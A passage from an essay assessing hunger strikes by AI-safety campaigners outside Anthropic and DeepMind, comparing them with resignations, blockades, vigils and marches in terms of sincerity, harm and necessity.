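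The fear of looking ridiculous may still be exaggerated in this case. TechSpot called public worry about recursive self-improvement understandable and thought two of Callender's conditions for stopping, including his health limits, sounded "pretty sensible". It treated his other demands, such as the warning label, more drily. Journalists can evidently find a protest odd without treating the protester as mad, and a striker who speaks calmly and sets limits makes this easier.

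### Stopping early

Trazzi stopped on his seventh day, and a cynic could say that someone who truly expected AI to kill everyone would have held out longer. King faced the same suspicion in Albany in December 1961. After being arrested at a demonstration, he told a reporter that he would refuse bail and expected to spend Christmas in jail. Two days later he posted bail because local leaders had told him the city had made concessions, but the mayor promptly denied that it had. The black journalist Louis Lomax imagined people concluding that their leaders would get them into trouble and then run off. King went back to court some months later and chose jail, as described above.

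The suspicion was understandable because King had publicly promised to stay, but it is much less convincing against someone who stops for medical reasons. Suppose a sincere striker who has fainted is 90% likely to stop when two doctors advise it, and an insincere one is certain to. Someone who was 90% sure of Trazzi's sincerity should then be about 89% sure after he stops. Trazzi announced that he was stopping in a post quoted by The San Francisco Standard (2025). He said the movement would continue and that Reichstadter and Sheremet were still on strike, so he wasn't pretending that the cause no longer mattered.

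Stopping early shows that a striker was unwilling to die, or became unwilling, but it is weak evidence about whether they believe their own warning. Someone can expect a catastrophe and also see that starving to death would not prevent it.

### Making villains of executives

Samin objected to Trazzi that a hunger strike is a bad tool for anyone who doesn't want to portray the target as a villain. On this view, a hunger strike suggests that the people responsible would rather let someone suffer than give way, whereas other protests can simply suggest that a decision is wrong. Trazzi answered that he had never portrayed Hassabis as a villain.

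Another participant asked whether any protest could avoid the problem, since accusing someone of risking human extinction makes them sound villainous however polite the accuser is. This is a reasonable point about the accusation, but it doesn't show that the fast makes the accusation more credible. As Samin replied, a hunger strike is not much evidence that executives have neglected to check whether their products are dangerous. The person he was answering agreed, but thought the executives' failure even to comment was some evidence that they lack empathy.

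Coldness towards strikers is a different fault from recklessness in building AI, though. An executive could be kind to a striker and still build something catastrophic, or ignore every protester and run a very careful laboratory. If a campaign teaches the public to judge AI companies by how they treat strikers, a company may be able to satisfy the public with small courtesies and a sympathetic statement, without making its work any safer.

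Ferreira reported that Callender said a long fast would be bad press for Anthropic. Biggs observes that protesters often conceal such calculations because people resent manipulation. Callender's openness is more honest, but it lets readers see his suffering as a publicity tactic. They may then trust his warning less, even while accepting that he believes it.

### The activists' own circle

The commenter who spoke of "delusional self-harm" also expected Reichstadter's fast to draw attention mainly from people who already agreed with him. The commenter underestimated the press's interest, but it is fair to ask whom a protester's suffering is meant to convince.

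Biggs's account emphasizes the movement's own supporters, who need to know whether its leaders are committed or are using the cause for money or power. During a lockout at the textile mills of Ahmedabad in 1918, hungry workers complained that Gandhi and another leader traveled by car and ate elegant food. The next day Gandhi gave up food and cars. The fast put some pressure on the mill owners, but it was also a response to the workers' complaint.

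A hunger strike by an AI campaigner may earn trust in the same way and make others feel that they should do more. That can help a movement without making its warning more believable to outsiders. It can also become unhealthy if campaigners start to judge each other's seriousness by how long they go without food.

Some of the companies' employees belong to this circle too. One argument for fasting at Anthropic instead of at a more reckless company was that many Anthropic staff care about safety, so a striker at the entrance might start a debate among them. Samin doubted that the sympathetic staff at DeepMind had changed their minds, since some of them already thought catastrophe more likely than most campaigners do. If they believe the warning and still come to work, more proof of a stranger's sincerity probably won't sway them. They may think that a careful company is better than the alternative,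 and a striker would have to answer that argument.

### If they believe it, why do so few act?

Pho described a gap between the AI safety movement's urgent warnings and its reluctance to take drastic measures. A sceptic could argue that the movement's members may not really believe their warnings, because people who thought that they and their children might soon die would surely do more than hold conferences. Reichstadter, who was not a sceptic, made a similar complaint in 2025 when he urged people to act as if the emergency were real.

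The fact that a campaigner hasn't gone on hunger strike is very weak evidence of insincerity, because few sincere campaigners go on one. In the earlier example, 9 in 1,000 sincere campaigners and 1 in 1,000 insincere ones went on hunger strike, leaving 991 sincere and 999 insincere campaigners who didn't. Learning that a campaigner has not gone on hunger strike should therefore lower belief in their sincerity only from 50% to 49.8%, although learning that they have can be strong evidence of sincerity.

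The sceptic can reply that even if most believers wouldn't fast, they would surely take some other drastic step. If half of sincere campaigners would take one and only 5% of insincere ones would, then taking none would lower the chance that a campaigner is sincere from 50% to about 34%. But sincere campaigners may see no drastic step worth taking. Samin feared AI as much as the strikers did, yet he begged them to stop because he thought the fasts would fail. Someone who believes the danger is real may sensibly choose less dramatic work that seems more likely to help.

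A movement with such a frightening belief also has good reason to distrust dramatic acts. If a member decides that the stakes justify giving up their life, friends who share the belief should assume the member has probably made a mistake. This caution can save lives, though it makes the movement look less urgent.

### A different audience by late 2026

Critics have less reason to doubt that AI safety will become a major public issue than they did when Reichstadter first sat down outside Anthropic. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Being somewhat concerned about extinction is very different from expecting it, but strikers no longer have to introduce the idea to most of the people walking past.

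Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) surveyed 120 academic experts, and 69% thought disruptive tactics were effective for issues that already had high public awareness and support. AI fits that description better than it did in 2025, so forceful protest may now be more useful, although a lone hunger striker disrupts very little.

People also have better evidence than a stranger's hunger strike. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon had left the company over such fears. Resigning is a sacrifice too, but Coxon's warning is more credible than Callender's chiefly because he had worked inside Anthropic and could report what people there believed. His colleagues may still be wrong, since they too are predicting something that hasn't happened.

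Anthropic's own warnings also help the strikers, because a company that has published them can hardly dismiss Callender as a crank for repeating what it said on the pavement. A sentence about human extinction in a share prospectus is still weak evidence that the company believes the danger is serious, since prospectuses routinely list remote dangers, partly to protect the company from lawsuits.

The company's sincerity is then in doubt as well. By Henrich's standard, a cook who says the mushrooms may be deadly but keeps serving them isn't very convincing. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model, announced during Callender's strike, is at least a small action that matches its words. The company could also argue that rivals would carry on without it, so continuing to build doesn't show that its warnings are insincere. But it would have to make that argument to people who are now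 worried themselves, and Reichstadter had asked Amodei to make it in person more than a year earlier.

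## Would a less harmful protest have done as well?

Reichstadter could have spent the same thirty days outside Anthropic with his folding chair, chalkboard and letter, and gone home each evening to eat. Whether his fast was necessary depends on how much it added to the protest's effect.

The necessity test compares a protest with the less harmful acts open to the protester at the time. An Anthropic engineer's resignation might have carried more weight than anything Reichstadter did, but he was a former jeweller who didn't work there, so he couldn't resign. The harm of a fast also has to be justified by what it adds over a less harmful protest, not over doing nothing. If, to use invented numbers, a 30-day fast had a 3% chance of winning a meeting with Amodei and a 30-day vigil with meals had a 2% chance, the one extra percentage point would have to justify the month of starvation.

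The striker's suffering counts in this comparison even though the striker consented to it. Self-immolation, for example, is unacceptable even if a person chooses it freely, because it destroys a life for a cause the person could have served by living.

### What "last resort" requires

The common view that a hunger strike should be a last resort can't be taken literally, because nobody would ever reach that point. The political theorist Michael Walzer observed that a government considering war can always send another diplomatic note, and a campaigner can likewise always write another letter. Rawls had a more usable rule for civil disobedience, which was that people should normally appeal in good faith through legal channels first, but could stop once experience showed that further appeals were pointless. In extreme cases, he thought they might not have to try legal means first.

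Trying milder methods takes time, and how much time a protester can spare depends on how soon they expect the danger. Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI said in November 2025 that there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. If extinction were one year away, six months of petitioning would use up half the time left. A protester who expects the danger in twenty years can't cite lack of time as a reason to skip milder methods.

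When protesters judge whether a less harmful method would work, they can also count what others have already tried. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* describes a common sequence: researchers and campaigners sound the alarm, powerful interests ignore them, demonstrations follow, and some activists turn to direct action when those have too little effect. The open letter of 2023 had asked for a six-month pause and the leading companies had carried on, so Reichstadter didn't need to try the same thing himself.

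But he delivered his specific request to Amodei on the first or second day of his fast, so he had stopped eating before Amodei had any real chance to answer. He could have waited two weeks for a reply before starting.

### Resigning with money at stake

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his equity was worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's net worth.

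In May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported on the agreements in Vox. OpenAI then said it would not take back anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from the promise not to criticise it. Kokotajlo kept his shares. In June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks. He later founded the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters estimated how much Anthropic's training delay would achieve.

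This is a much better record than any of the hunger strikes has, though OpenAI kept building AI. It also shows an advantage of risking money rather than health, since a company can give the money back, which it can't do with a damaged kidney.

Resigning, too, burdens people other than the protester. Kokotajlo's family shared the risk to their savings, and when a worried employee leaves, the company has one fewer person arguing for caution.

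Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 led to more than news coverage. Campaigners in Britain responded with an emergency protest calling for government action, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, and Coxon joined a rally at Anthropic two months later. Anthropic's share offering has since given many more of its employees something to lose by leaving, but it did not give people who never worked there anything similar to give up.

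### Accepting arrest

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* reports that police told them they were on private property and could keep protesting from the public pavement a few feet away. They refused to move. The police cited them and cut the chain.

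Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, was the first of them to stand trial in the city. She planned to rely on the necessity defence, which excuses illegal conduct if it prevents a more serious harm, as Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* explains. Under California law, the defendant must also have had no adequate legal alternative, and the police had pointed one out. Her lawyer subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify about the dangers of AI, but the court quashed the subpoena. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, did testify.

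The jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. Her lawyer told Gazetteer SF that the judge then dismissed one of them, interfering with a business, on free-speech grounds. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve, and imposed fines and fees that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, which her lawyer planned to challenge. She went to jail on 14 August 2026, aged 69. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report, says her fears about AI did not persuade the jury that breaking the law was justified, but it is unclear whether the judge let jurors consider the necessity defence.

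Seven days in jail probably did her less lasting harm than a month without food would have. The sentence also brought her a much larger audience than the trial had. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at Stop AI's press conference before her first day in court. After the sentence, outlets in Britain and Israel covered the case, and the American programme Democracy Now! interviewed her (*AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*). *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who called the trial farcical because a woman was going to jail for non-violent protest while AI executives who admit their products may cause extinction were not.

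However, the publicity came almost eighteen months after the blockade, whereas Reichstadter was giving interviews about his fast within days. Arrest can also end a protest at the place where the protester most wants to be, while a hunger striker on the pavement can come back the next morning. In November 2025, police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI for allegedly violating a judge's order to keep away.

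A blockade followed by arrest burdens many people besides the protester who goes to jail. Workers can't use the door, security guards and police have to deal with the protesters, and a trial takes up the time of twelve jurors who had no part in the dispute. The 2025 blockade fell on a Saturday, which probably spared most of OpenAI's staff. The district attorney said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety for their ends. A chained door could be dangerous if people inside needed to leave quickly, although nobody appears to have been hurt.

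Members of Stop AI used a similar tactic at Anthropic on 19 November 2026, the day the company went public. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that more than 100 people rallied there. From around noon, dozens of them sat or stood in the doorway. Private security could not persuade them to leave, and police began making arrests at about 2:30 p.m., according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026).

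Reichstadter was one of the four people arrested. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that the police planned to give each of them a ticket and a court date, then release them. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who had considered a fast of her own in 2025, helped block the entrance and said, "This is a crime scene." Police in New York arrested at least four more people at the Nasdaq exchange that day, but those protesters belonged to a different group that mainly objected to the risk to people's pensions.

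### Vigils and marches

A vigil has the physical presence of a hunger strike without the starvation. Waging Nonviolence (2025) tells AI campaigners to take heart from the "single teenager with a placard" who started a worldwide movement of school students. That teenager, Greta Thunberg, sat outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018 and missed three weeks of lessons before an election. Her protest did her no physical harm, and she could keep returning every Friday.

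Most people who protest with placards don't start a movement, and we rarely hear about them. The British peace campaigner Brian Haw camped opposite Parliament for almost ten years from 2001, first against sanctions on Iraq and then against the war. He became famous, but the government did not change its policy because of him. He also left a wife and seven children at home, so even a vigil can be hard on other people if it goes on long enough.

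Marches spread the burden over more people. Futurism reported that nearly 200 protesters gathered at Anthropic in March 2026 and called on Amodei to commit publicly to pausing AI development. They then marched to OpenAI and to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Reichstadter took part, and Trazzi, one of the organisers, called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. If each marcher gave up four hours, together they gave up about 800, slightly more than the 720 hours in Reichstadter's thirty days, and none of them risked organ damage by marching.

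Amodei didn't give the commitment they asked for. The delay he announced in November affected one model and fell well short of it.

| Protest | Who pays | Can the harm be reversed? | Who can do it | What it shows about the protester | What it has achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger strike | Mainly the striker; also relatives and medical staff | Often, but organ damage may be permanent and death is final | Almost anyone, at some risk to their health | Willingness to suffer | Press coverage; three more people began fasts within weeks of Reichstadter's in 2025; no demand met |
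| Resigning and risking equity | The employee and family; sometimes cautious colleagues | Mostly; Kokotajlo kept his equity | Employees only | Sincerity, and knowledge of the company | Former OpenAI staff became free to criticise it; a lasting public role for Kokotajlo |
| Blockade, arrest and trial | Protesters, workers, police, jurors | Mostly, though a conviction can last | Anyone able to risk jail | Willingness to accept punishment | International coverage of Kaufmyn's jailing; no halt |
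| Long vigil | The protester; sometimes family | Usually, except for the lost time | People with time to spare | Persistence | A worldwide movement in Thunberg's case; fame but no change of policy in Haw's |
| Lawful march | Many people, a few hours each; some police time and traffic | Almost entirely | Almost anyone, if others will come | Little about any one marcher, more about the size of the movement | Nearly 200 people at Anthropic; no commitment to pause |

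Resigning has the best record in the table, but it is open to the fewest people. Of the protests open to everyone, marches and vigils do the least harm, but they may not attract attention.

### The outsider's reply

The best defence of a hunger striker is that an outsider with no equity to refuse, no office to resign from and no audience may have few other ways to be heard. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how advocates traditionally worked behind the scenes, in jobs at the AI companies, in government or at think tanks. A jeweller who becomes frightened of AI at 40 can't easily join them. He can go to a demonstration, but Stop AI's experience with the press suggests that hardly anyone would report it. One more person makes little difference to a march of 200, but a single hunger striker can be the subject of a news story.

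This reply is right that the fasts won publicity. But the 2025 strikers also wanted answers from Amodei and Hassabis, and they got none during the fasts. A protest outside the same offices without fasting could hardly have done worse at getting them. So fasting may have been needed to attract reporters but not to get a reply, and a striker who defends the fast by pointing to its publicity should admit that publicity was a large part of the aim.

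Some people who lack power still have alternatives to a hunger strike. Huck profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who paused her degree at the University of Leicester because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. She leaflets, organises media campaigns, gives talks and helped to organise the emergency protest after Coxon resigned. She is giving up a good deal, but she can return to her studies. Her work may have achieved very little, and it is hard to know, but the same is true of most of the fasts.

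### What these strikers could have done instead

Reichstadter had fewer options than the others who fasted outside an office, but he had experience getting attention. Morgan reports that in June 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. By September 2025 he had also helped to blockade OpenAI. A fast was less harmful to other people than another blockade would have been, so he chose well if only harm to others matters. But a vigil was the obvious thing to try first if the harm to his own body matters too.

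He could at least say that nobody knew how an AI company would react to a hunger strike. It is fair to judge whether a protest was necessary by what the protester could reasonably have known at the time.

Trazzi could have supported Reichstadter without fasting. He already made videos about AI policy, and he could have stood outside DeepMind with a sign and filmed. The march he helped to organise six months later made a similar demand without anyone fainting. His defenders could argue that the fast gave him the reputation he needed to bring people together, but I know of no evidence for that. Marching was possible in Britain too. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that hundreds of people marched there in early 2026, outside the offices of DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta.

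Shadrach was stuck in India without a visa or funding. But he interviewed people on YouTube during his hunger strike, and he could have done that without fasting.

Callender's fast is the hardest to defend as necessary. He knew, or could easily have found out, that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had responded to the earlier fasts. He also had more allies than Reichstadter. On 18 November, five days before he stopped eating, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) made his complaint publicly, and the next day more than 100 people made it outside the building where he would sit. Ferreira reported that he was counting on bad press for Anthropic, but the company was already getting it from critics who weren't fasting.

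He could answer that all of this had failed to stop Anthropic, and that, judging by the company's own statements about AI-accelerated research, there was less time for slower methods. That is a serious reply, but it would support trying something new, and a hunger strike at Anthropic was no longer new.

Other supporters found gentler ways to help Callender. Those who sat with him around empty plates on Thanksgiving made much the same point in one afternoon. Parker's planned four-day fast was also far less dangerous than an open-ended one, so it needed much less justification.

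Each further day of a fast must also be necessary, because the faster can always stop. Business Insider, Futurism, The Epoch Times and The San Francisco Standard had all spoken to Reichstadter by his twelfth day. He went on for another eighteen days, while his medical risk grew and Amodei stayed silent, and told Gazetteer SF that he stopped because his "body was beginning to shut down". He already had most of the publicity by the second week, and he could have waited there for a conversation without fasting.
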